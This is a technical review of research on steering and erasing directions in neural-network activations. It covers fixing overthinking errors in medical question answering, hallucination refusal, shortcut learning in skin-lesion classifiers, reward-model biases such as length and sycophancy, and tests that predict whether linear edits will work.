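These errors are an attractive target for an edit because the model evidently has what it needs to answer correctly, and its activations contain some sign of the problem. A linear probe on the last token of a finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, so the signal is reliable but weak, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. (The paper's abstract reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the balanced accuracy is 62.3%.)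 A second probe, which compared overthinking errors with correct answers to the same questions, reached 81.5%.

At the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, detection was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 54.4% compared with 50% for guessing.

### Steering against overthinking

Liu tried 29 versions of steering on Llama, nearly all on the full test set of 1,273 questions. Some added the difference between the mean activations for correct and wrong answers, computed either for one type of error or as a direction shared by all three types. Others used a probe's weights, several layers at once, activations from the end of the question, or subspaces of up to five dimensions. The table gives typical results, along with results for two other edits, a projection and a small neural network. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the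 edit had no effect.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction shared by all three types | −12.1 | < 0.001 |
| Add the direction for one type | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 | 0.28 |
| Add a direction from the end of the question | +1.6 | 0.24 |
| Add the overthinking probe's weights, α = 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| The same, α = 3 | −3.8 | 0.01 |
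| Project out the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 0.01 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 | 0.025 |

None of the 29 tests showed a significant improvement in accuracy. In 22 of them, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, and in the other seven it fell significantly. Liu's summary of the result as a change of about zero therefore fits only the 22. A small benefit remains possible. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a benefit of the size Liu was looking for, and because the tests share questions and use similar vectors, they are less independent than their number suggests.

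In three runs that Liu examined in detail, the edits changed 38% to 56% of the answers. Two of the edits turned at least twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Between 33% and 52% of the answers also went to a single option, although the questions offer up to five.

Such losses are expected if a fixed vector acts directly on the answers. A vector that favours A, for example, helps when the correct answer is A but hurts when it is C. A fixed vector could help indirectly, for instance by making the reasoning more careful, but Liu's vectors evidently didn't do that.

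The low temperature used in most of the tests may have left few errors for the edits to correct. Liu collected the original answers at a temperature of 0.8, which makes word choice fairly random, but ran most steering tests at 0.1, where the model gets most of the overthinking questions right without any edit. Liu therefore repeated one edit at 0.8 on 300 questions, and it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, a loss that a shortage of errors can't explain.

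Replications gave similar results. Nine versions of steering changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, using the direction for one type of error made no difference, and using the shared direction lowered Llama's accuracy by 7 points. Ten changes to the prompt didn't help on the medical questions either, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

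To show that the code worked, Liu used the same method to steer refusal. Adding a refusal direction increased refusals from 4 to at most 9 of 50 borderline prompts, and subtracting it had no effect. This rules out a broken implementation, but the effect is weak for a behaviour that other researchers steer easily. The refusal test also used later layers and larger multiples than the medical tests.

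### The specificity ratio

Liu's explanation for the failure is entanglement, measured with a new statistic called the specificity ratio. Let v be the direction for one type of error and m the unit vector along the average of the directions for all three types. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that lies outside m:

s = ‖v − (v·m)m‖² / ‖v‖².

The ratio is 0.119 for overthinking in Llama, so about 88% of the direction is common to all three types of error. The ratio is 0.999 for refusal. Liu suggests that an editor can steer a direction with a high ratio without disturbing anything else, but acknowledges that two cases can't validate the test.

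The comparison is weaker than it looks because the low ratio reflects how similar the three error directions are. For three unit vectors with an average cosine similarity of c, the average ratio is about 2(1 − c)/3, and Liu's reported c of 0.820 gives 0.12. One might expect this similarity, since each direction runs from wrong answers to correct ones. The ratio doesn't measure how much the directions overlap with the computation that produces correct answers.

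Refusal's high ratio means even less, because the average did not include refusal. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about 0.9998, whether or not it steered anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's ratio fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335.

The steering results also fit the explanation poorly. If the direction for one type of error is mostly the shared direction, adding either at the same strength should do similar harm. Yet one lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and the other by 12.1. The edit for one type first had to detect which type was present, so it may have worked differently, but Liu doesn't explain the gap.

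Projection gives more direct evidence of entanglement. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions changed it by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, with an average of +0.3. The overthinking direction did the most damage of the eleven, which would happen by chance one time in eleven. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so removing it deletes much less than removing a direction along which they vary a great deal.

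Liu calls this edit LEACE but says in a footnote that it is an ordinary perpendicular projection along the difference in means, which can damage features that LEACE would spare. A variant that adjusted the direction for how the activations vary lost only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Liu did not test LEACE itself, so we don't know how much of the damage a better linear edit could avoid. The results also fit another explanation, which Liu accepts as equally good, that the model needs the information along this direction to reason correctly.

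### Abstention and voting

A signal that can't correct a model's answers may still indicate which ones are unreliable. Liu trained a separate probe to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and used it to decide which questions to leave unanswered. Keeping the 60% of test answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Abstention needs only a rough ranking of answers, whereas a fixed vector used to correct them has to suit every question.

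The probe's ranking was rough, with an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions and 0.610 on the test set. The probe beat five measures computed from the same run of the model, the best of which scored 0.569 and was based on the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas the probe doesn't affect the model's answers.

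Voting, which takes the most common of ten sampled answers, did correct errors, raising test accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%. It corrects every overthinking error by definition, because the label requires at least six correct answers out of ten, but the overall gain is an empirical result. Using the probe to choose among the ten answers instead gave 70.7%. Both methods use ten times as much computation as a single answer, and neither changes how the model reasons.

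### Directions that detect and directions that control

Questions about things that don't exist are a more favourable case for a fixed vector, because the right response is always to decline to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model invented an answer about 70% of the time, even though a linear probe on its activations separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.0 from layer 5 on.

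They asked whether the direction that detects an invented name is also the one that makes the model decline. They built two detection directions and one control direction:

- The first detection direction is the difference in mean activations between questions about invented and real things.
- The second comes from the final matrix, which has one row for each token that the model can write. It is the average row for cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1").
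- The control direction also comes from the final matrix. It is the average row for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

The cosine between the second detection direction and the control direction is 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the angle lies between 78 and 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues regard this consistency as evidence of a general separation between knowing and acting.

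The word lists offer a simpler explanation. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these three overlaps alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Real rows aren't perpendicular, so the match may be partly luck. But using the same lists would make similar values in several models much less surprising.

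The difference in means has a cosine of −0.06 with the control direction, and this result doesn't depend on using word lists for both directions. But two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The two detection directions have a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, although both detect invented names almost perfectly. There is therefore no single detection direction whose angle with the control direction could show how detection and control are related.

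Galeone and colleagues show that the angle doesn't predict whether an edit will work. Gemma normally puts a code-block marker around JSON, a data format, and adding one direction from the final matrix removed the marker every time. A direction built from the difference in activations was nearly perpendicular to it, as with invented names. Llama 3.2-1B has about the same angle as Gemma but declines every question about an invented thing.

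Behavioural tests are better evidence that a direction can work for detection without working for control. Adding the difference in means made Gemma decline less often. Removing the component along the second detection direction at the end of the network left the model's next word essentially unchanged. But adding that direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse any real questions, so "failed control" is too strong.

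Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The edit clearly helps, but it is uncertain how much the rotation contributes because they didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, the refusal rate was 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one.

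This success is also more limited than correcting a wrong diagnosis. The model can decline in the same way for every invented name, so the vector doesn't have to supply any facts.

### A small model misled by correlations

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studied a model with only 25.7 million parameters and fixed the criteria for success in advance. The model takes observations of several variables as input and estimates how much one would change if someone set the value of another. When a hidden common cause gives the correlation the opposite sign from the true effect, the model's estimates follow the correlation, even though a linear probe can read the causal structure from its activations.

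Xun first traced the problem to activations at the misleading observations' tokens in two layers. Blanking out the observations changed the model's answers, and transplanting those activations reproduced 89% of the change. The transplant requires a second set of activations for every case, and only 48 of 608 cases met the conditions for the test.

Next came ordinary steering with the average difference between the two sets of activations. To measure the result, Xun fitted a line through the model's estimates:

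estimate = a × (true effect) + b.

A perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0, where b reflects how strongly the misleading correlation influences the model. Steering lowered b from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, still far above the target of 0.08.

Xun interprets this as movement in the right direction, but *a* also fell, from 0.824 to 0.677 and then to 0.572. At full strength, both numbers had fallen by about 31%. On average, the edit made all the estimates smaller without making them follow the true effect more closely.

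Computing a separate vector for each prompt changed the results by less than 0.03. Xun concludes that linear edits at this site can't succeed, which goes further than the evidence. The experiment tested two strengths of one kind of vector, averaged over all the observation tokens. The transplant changed each token separately and worked much better, so the averaging may have discarded information that mattered and that a trained linear map might have kept.

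### Edits that depend on the input

A more flexible edit than adding one vector everywhere might avoid some of these failures. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes ITI's limits to applying the same edit uniformly, which can spoil answers that were already correct. Its own method adjusts the strength of the edit to the answer in progress and leaves correct answers alone. It scored 80.6% on TruthfulQA for truthfulness and informativeness combined, well above ITI in the same tests. Another successor, LITO, generates answers at several strengths and selects the most accurate, so it is partly a method of choosing between answers, like voting.

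Adjusting an edit's strength requires a detector that works in the new setting. Liu switched on the medical edit only when a probe predicted that the answer would probably be wrong. But the probe was trained on finished answers, and halfway through an answer it gave 93% of tokens a less than 50% chance of leading to a correct answer. None of the four versions changed accuracy significantly on 300 questions. Xun's detector passed its initial checks, but it never activated in 2,400 answers to cases that needed correction, and it activated in about 7% of answers to cases that didn't.

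Liu trained a small neural network to move the activations of overthinking errors towards the average for correct answers. This was the only edit that significantly improved Llama's medical answers. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. The gain needs replication, because the unedited model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

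Liu takes the result as preliminary evidence that nonlinear edits can work around the entanglement. But the network differed from the other edits both in being nonlinear and in being trained to transform each activation according to its position. Wang and Veitch's linear map was also trained, and it far outperformed the difference in means on TruthfulQA. Liu didn't train a linear map on the medical questions, so the gain may come more from training than from nonlinearity.

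## Image classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues

An image classifier can make many errors because it relies on a single irrelevant cue that is visible in the photographs. ISIC 2019 contains about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. Some of the photographs include a coloured sticking plaster, but only beside melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles). A network trained on this collection can learn to treat a plaster as evidence of a harmless mole, and may then miss a melanoma that has a plaster next to it.

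This is called shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language. Shortcuts are easy to overlook because the test photographs usually show plasters beside the same kinds of mole as the training photographs, so relying on the plasters raises the measured accuracy. But a researcher can test for this shortcut by pasting a plaster into any photograph and seeing what changes. Sycophancy and reasoning errors are much harder to test this way.

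### Class artifact compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, developed two corrections, which they call class artifact compensation. Both use a direction for the irrelevant cue, or artefact:

1. For each image in a class, compute a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the prediction, and group similar heatmaps together. A group in which the influential pixels lie on a plaster suggests a shortcut, though a person has to confirm it.
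2. Record the activations at one layer for images with the artefact and images without it.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and scale its weight vector to a unit vector v.
4. Compute z, the average activation of the images without the artefact.

The projective version then edits the network as it runs:

h′ = h − (v·(h − z))v.

Like Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit, this method moves every activation to a fixed position along the direction, here the position of the average clean image. The augmentative version instead continues training the network, adding the artefact at random to images of all classes, either as pixels or as a vector in the activations. The artefact then no longer predicts the class, so the network has to use other features.

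Anders and colleagues tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits, after colouring a fifth of the training examples of one digit. When every test digit had that colour, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10%. Further training with the colour spread over all the digits brought it back to around 99%. The projective version also helped on coloured digits, while projecting out a random direction severely damaged performance.

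For plasters, the researchers used projection. Adding the plaster direction v to the activations at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of a nevus from 0.51 to 0.94, so the direction strongly affects the diagnosis. Projection brought both probabilities back close to their original values. But projecting along v deletes anything added along v, so this mainly shows that the edit does little harm, not that it removes the effect of real plasters. The evidence for an effect on real plasters comes from heatmaps for three photographs, in which the edit made the plaster less influential and the lesion more so.

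The projection leaves clean images unchanged only if they all have about the same component along v. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The assumption can fail because the direction is wrong, or because the network represents the artefact and useful features in overlapping directions.

### Why a classifier can find the wrong direction

The classifier weights that best detect an artefact don't always match the direction in which the network represents it. Suppose a plaster adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and the brightness of the photograph shifts both coordinates equally. The first coordinate alone is an unreliable sign of a plaster, because a bright photograph also raises it. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the effect of brightness, so the best classifier has weights along (1, −1), even though the plaster is represented along (1,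 0).

Projecting out the classifier's direction changes the plaster's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the original effect remains in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate now depends on the plaster too. The difference in means gives the direction (1, 0), provided average brightness is the same with and without plasters.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the unrelated variation a distractor and recommend the difference in means for this reason. In their tests, the classifier's direction better separated images with an artefact from those without, but the difference in means was closer to the change the artefact caused.

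Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, pasted artefacts into images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared that change with the difference in means and with the classifier's weights. For one artefact, a bright reflection on the skin, the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the change in VGG16, a standard image network, while the classifier's weights had a similarity of 0.18. In ResNet18, another such network, the figures were 0.62 and 0.34.

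Those directions came from matched pairs, the same image with and without the artefact. When Bareeva and colleagues used ordinary, unmatched photographs instead, the difference in means became less accurate in every case. For plasters in a third network, EfficientNet-B0, its cosine with the true change was −0.08. Photographs with plasters probably differ from the others in other ways too, such as the patient or the camera, and the difference in means includes those differences.

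A more accurate direction can also reduce accuracy more on clean photographs. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC 2019, trained networks on the data, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on (∇f·v)², the squared sensitivity to the artefact in the first-order formula. With the timestamp on every test photograph, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% when v was the difference in means, and to 59% when v was the weights of a standard linear classifier. On clean photographs, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the difference in means and to 82% with the classifier weights.

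### The cost of editing every image

Bareeva and colleagues used projection to remove three artefacts (plasters, pen marks and reflections) from the skin-lesion networks at once. When they applied it to every image, accuracy on clean photographs fell by 16 to 34 points, even though the directions came from matched pairs. EfficientNet-B0 dropped from 85.3% to 51.5%. Its F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, was 8.5%, the same as a network would score by giving every photograph the same label.

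The clean photographs varied a great deal along the artefact directions. For instance, pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, give an activation a large component along the reflection direction.

Learning a shortcut can itself make a network's representations of the irrelevant cue and the class overlap. In one experiment with computer-generated birds, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training images of one species and labelled those images as the other species. In the trained ResNet18, images of that other species without the box also had large components along the green-box direction. This may well be because the network had learned to give the box and the species the same label. Projecting out the direction lowered accuracy on images without the box from 98.8% to 40.1%.

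Part of the damage may come from the reference point z. Bareeva and colleagues appear to have computed it from clean images of the classes associated with each artefact. If so, the edit moves every lesion to where an average nevus or similar benign lesion lies along those directions, which could push the diagnosis towards those classes. They don't report trying a reference point averaged over all classes.

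### Editing only when the artefact is present

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy is to apply the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations or when the network predicts a class associated with it. The detector uses the classifier's weights, which separate the images well, and the edit uses the difference in means, which represents the artefact more accurately. The combined operation is not linear, for the same reason that activation capping is not.

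The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Conditional" means the edit required both conditions. In the last three columns, every test photograph has a reflection pasted onto it.

| Network | Clean, no edit | Clean, every image edited | Clean, conditional | Reflection, no edit | Reflection, every image edited | Reflection, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
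| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

The conditional edit almost eliminates the loss of accuracy on clean photographs, but it does little to reduce the networks' reliance on the shortcut. With reflections pasted onto every photograph, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 7.3 points, leaving all three networks far below their accuracy on clean photographs. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that the conditions sometimes fail to activate the edit when it is needed. The detectors were 92% to 98% accurate on held-out examples of reflections, but may have been less accurate on the pasted ones.

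Requiring only that the network predict an associated class worked better on these photographs, raising accuracy to 59.5% in ResNet18, 47.7% in VGG16 and 65.7% in EfficientNet-B0. On clean photographs, this version did not lower ResNet18's accuracy, but it lowered VGG16's by 1.3 points and EfficientNet-B0's by 6.7.

The best result was for the green box in ResNet18. With both conditions, the network classified 97.6% of clean birds correctly, and its accuracy on birds with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%. In the other two networks, the edit didn't remove the box's effect at all when applied to every image. Applying it only to some didn't help, since conditions only limit where an edit does damage.

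A conditional edit suits artefacts like these because it only has to detect whether a plaster or a box is in the picture. For sycophancy, it would have to detect whether the user is wrong, and for medical questions, whether the answer is wrong. A conditional edit also helps when a cue is irrelevant to one class but important to another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relies on hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing hurdles in every image might also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras.

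### Erasure that preserves task information

If no reliable detector exists, the edit has to apply to every image and should do as little damage as possible. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser called SPLICE for this purpose. Let P be the matrix that edits the activations x, z the unwanted property and y the label that the classifier should predict. SPLICE imposes two constraints:

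P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The first condition is standard for linear concept erasure, and LEACE also satisfies it. The second is new and requires the covariance between the activations and the task label to remain unchanged. Of the maps that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

Correlation still has a price, as in the earlier example of length and quality. If a plaster contributes b to the activation and a nevus contributes q, both properties have variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ, then erasure requires P(b + ρq) = 0, which gives

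Pb = −ρPq.

At a correlation of 0.9, a plaster now counts against a nevus almost as strongly as the nevus's own features count for it. The second constraint can't prevent this, but fitting the eraser to matched pairs does.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice of eraser sometimes makes no difference. If two projections send the same directions to zero, and a developer then retrains the last linear layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the two classifiers make identical predictions. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited activations, so the retrained layer can compensate for any difference between them. The proof assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum. The choice matters if the developer uses regularisation or, as is usual with a large language model, leaves the last layer unchanged.

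In classification experiments comparing SPLICE with LEACE, the last layer was retrained with regularisation. In one experiment, a model had to recognise professors from short biographies after information about gender was removed from its representations. In another, it had to recognise toxic comments after information about the comments' language was removed. The more strongly the task label and the removed property were correlated in the training data, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE on test data without that correlation.

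They also edited the last layer of three Llama models, without retraining, to remove stereotypes ("plumber" suggests a man) but keep facts ("waitress" means a woman). The models continued sentences about people in various professions. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: no edit / LEACE / SPLICE | Fact: no edit / LEACE / SPLICE |
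|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 0.85 / 0.79 | 15.71 / 12.14 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 20.2 / 16.32 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 19.02 / 7.68 / 13.43 |

Both erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual effect. Holstege and colleagues say that SPLICE preserved or increased this effect, but in Llama 3 it fell by about 30%. All the edited stereotype values are slightly below 1, so a stereotypically male job now makes "he" a little less likely. The formula for Pb predicts a small reversal when stereotype and fact are positively correlated.

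The only image experiment is a visual check, in which Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to remove smiling from the raw pixels of celebrity photographs where smiling and glasses usually went together. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without, which kept the glasses detectable. They also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, because it preserves the covariance even when that requires a larger edit. It is therefore still unclear whether SPLICE would make an unconditional edit safe for a skin-lesion network.

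### Comparison with retraining

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared projection with four methods that retrain all or part of the network. It used small datasets in which the artefact and the class almost always occurred together, as often happens in medicine. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the correlation. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so an outside replication would be useful.

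All the other methods, including projection, need labels showing which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, as Anders and colleagues do, but this worked poorly when the artefact was complex or the exceptions were very rare. Rare exceptions also make it hard to choose an edit's settings. If the validation set contains only two or three melanomas with a plaster beside them, a developer can't reliably tell which correction works best.

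## Tests that predict whether a linear edit will work

A test on the activations that predicts which edits will work would be very useful when counterexamples are too scarce for trial and error. Researchers have proposed several such tests, most of which measure how well a direction separates examples of the behaviour from other examples. Some correlate with success across many behaviours but are often wrong about a single behaviour. Two tests from the work on factual errors, the specificity ratio and the angle between detection and control directions, were poor predictors of whether an edit would work.

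### Removing one direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues based their test on INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its weight vector. They ran one round on the final-layer activations of each reward model, reasoning that if a single direction carries a bias, a second classifier trained after the projection should do no better than chance. They present the results as independent evidence for their division of biases into low and high complexity. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the first classifier and then of the second.

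| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Position | Style | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.659 → 0.536 | 0.606 → 0.378 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.669 → 0.621 | 0.613 → 0.489 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.723 → 0.535 | 0.771 → 0.455 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 | 0.566 → 0.511 |
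| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.732 → 0.537 | 0.491 → 0.534 |

Length, hedging and position mostly behave as the classification predicts. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, for instance, the score for length falls from almost perfect to chance. Fein and colleagues note one partial exception, length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. They suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions.

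By the paper's own rule, style belongs with the removable biases. The rule is that a single direction captures a bias if the AUROC after one removal is near 0.5. For style, that score is about 0.53 in four of the five models and averages 0.55, compared with 0.63 for length. Fein and colleagues count style as complex because the first classifier was far from perfect, but a signal can be faint and still lie along one direction. Style was also easier to detect before any removal, in every model, than position was in DeBERTa or Skywork-Llama-8B.

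The sycophancy scores measure something different from the hedging scores. The hedging classifier separates answers that have the feature from answers that lack it, while the sycophancy classifier separates agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a user who is right. A sycophancy score near chance means that the classifier can't separate the two kinds of agreement, as one would expect if both lie along a single direction for agreement. The table's caption gives this interpretation, which is more convincing than the main text's view that the same scores are a sign of "redundant or multi-pathway encoding". Scores well below 0.5, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B's 0.378, aren't evidence of many pathways either, because a classifier that usually ranks new examples in the wrong order has probably fitted noise in a small sample.

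A comparable test would separate replies that agree with the user from replies that disagree. A single direction might well capture that difference completely. The test would then predict success, but the edit would fail because it would also remove agreement with users who are right.

A more serious problem with the rule is that a second classifier may succeed simply because the first one's weights were a poor choice of direction, as they were in Roger's experiment on GPT-2. So the 0.770 for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B doesn't show that the model uses several directions. The test also projects out a classifier's weights to predict the effect of an edit that projects out the difference in means.

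Their length experiment provides a check. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between concise and verbose versions of the same correct solutions.

| Reward model | AUROC for length after one removal | Gap, before → after the edit (points) | Share of gap removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.509 | 25.0 → 6.4 | 74 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.587 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 27 |
| DeBERTa | 0.608 | 34.2 → 0.8 | 98 |
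| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.655 | 13.9 → 3.1 | 78 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.770 | 11.8 → 3.0 | 75 |

The edit removed about the same share of the gap in the lowest-scoring model as in the highest-scoring one. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no evidence that the test ranks models correctly. The test did worse for position, because the edit worked best in DeBERTa, where position was hard to read.

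### Markers, sample size and curvature

The near-perfect first scores for length and hedging owe something to how Fein and colleagues built the examples. Every hedged answer opens with the same phrase, so the classifier has an explicit marker to find. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how much such markers matter in tests for demographic bias. They assume that texts with a marker form two bell-shaped clusters, s standard deviations apart, and that texts without one lie midway between them. If a share α of the texts carry a marker, the best possible AUROC is

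α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The three terms correspond to the possible cases when we draw one text from each group and compare their scores. Both texts carry a marker with probability α², and then the full distance s separates them. If only one does, the distance is s/2. If neither does, each text is equally likely to score higher. For very large s, the sum becomes 1 − (1 − α)²/2, so even with a perfectly clear marker, any classifier, linear or nonlinear, reaches an AUROC of at most 0.755 when 30% of texts contain the marker and 0.595 when 10% do.

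When every text carries a marker, AUROC quickly approaches 1 as s increases. It reaches 0.998 at an s of 4, and Hai and Li measured s at about 8 to 40 in six open-weight models. An AUROC of 1.0 on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model represents a property, and even weaker evidence of how readable the property is in ordinary text.

Low scores can mislead too, because the sample may be too small. Hai and Li estimate the smallest share of marked texts that n test examples can reveal as

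α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n),

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the tester will accept. With 100 texts, s = 1, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, about half the texts must carry a marker. The factor 2.05 follows from treating the first formula as a straight line, which is reasonable only for small s. At s = 8 the estimate is 6%, but the full formula gives about 16%.

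When a test falls below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend calling it "underpowered" rather than calling the model unbiased. The same caution applies after an edit, because a chance-level score on a small sample of ordinary text doesn't show that the edit removed anything.

Curvature can also make a linear classifier fail. If a model represents a property on a sphere, as it represents the weekdays on a circle, a linear classifier uses straight-line distances through the sphere. These can't exceed the diameter, 2/√κ for curvature κ, however far apart two groups lie along the surface. A nonlinear classifier can recover some of the difference.

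All of this concerns whether a classifier can read a property. A developer still needs to know whether the later layers use it.

### Consistency across examples

In 2024 Tan and colleagues showed that steering works much better on some behaviours than on others. Some hardly responded at any layer or strength, and for others the steering vector often had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun looked for the cause in the activations, using 36 datasets that they had tested. Each contains 1,000 two-choice questions about a chat model's personality or attitudes, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

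Braun had Llama-2-7B-Chat read each question twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations at layer 13 for question i. The steering vector s is the average of these differences over 250 questions. Directional agreement is their mean cosine similarity with that average:

A = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ·s) / (‖dᵢ‖‖s‖).

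The differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have an average of (1, 0), and A is 0.89. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but A is only 0.45 because neither is close in direction to (1, 0). The steering vector is the same in both cases, but it describes the examples much better in the first.

Braun's second measure, the discriminability index d′, shows how far apart the two groups of activations lie along s, relative to their spread:

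d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(v₊ + v₋)).

Here m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along s, and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. For two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92.

Braun measured success by steering the model on 500 new questions per dataset and recording how far the log-odds moved towards the answer that shows the behaviour. The log-odds moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement or higher d′ tended to have larger average effects and fewer questions on which the log-odds moved the wrong way.

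Part of the correlation between A and effect size is mechanical. If all the differences have length ℓ, then A equals ‖s‖/ℓ, so consistent differences average to a longer vector. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so longer vectors tended to have larger effects. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because to first order a longer vector changes the size of each effect but not its sign. That share fell as agreement rose, so vector length can't be the whole explanation.

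Directional agreement is a misleading way to choose between prompts. Braun tried seven ways of eliciting each behaviour, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples. These additions made the differences much more consistent across pairs. With an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough for most datasets to give a vector whose cosine similarity with the vector from all pairs exceeded 0.95. But no prompt type steered clearly better than the rest, and each moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. The instruction probably adds much the same difference to every pair, which raises directional agreement without making the behaviour easier to control.

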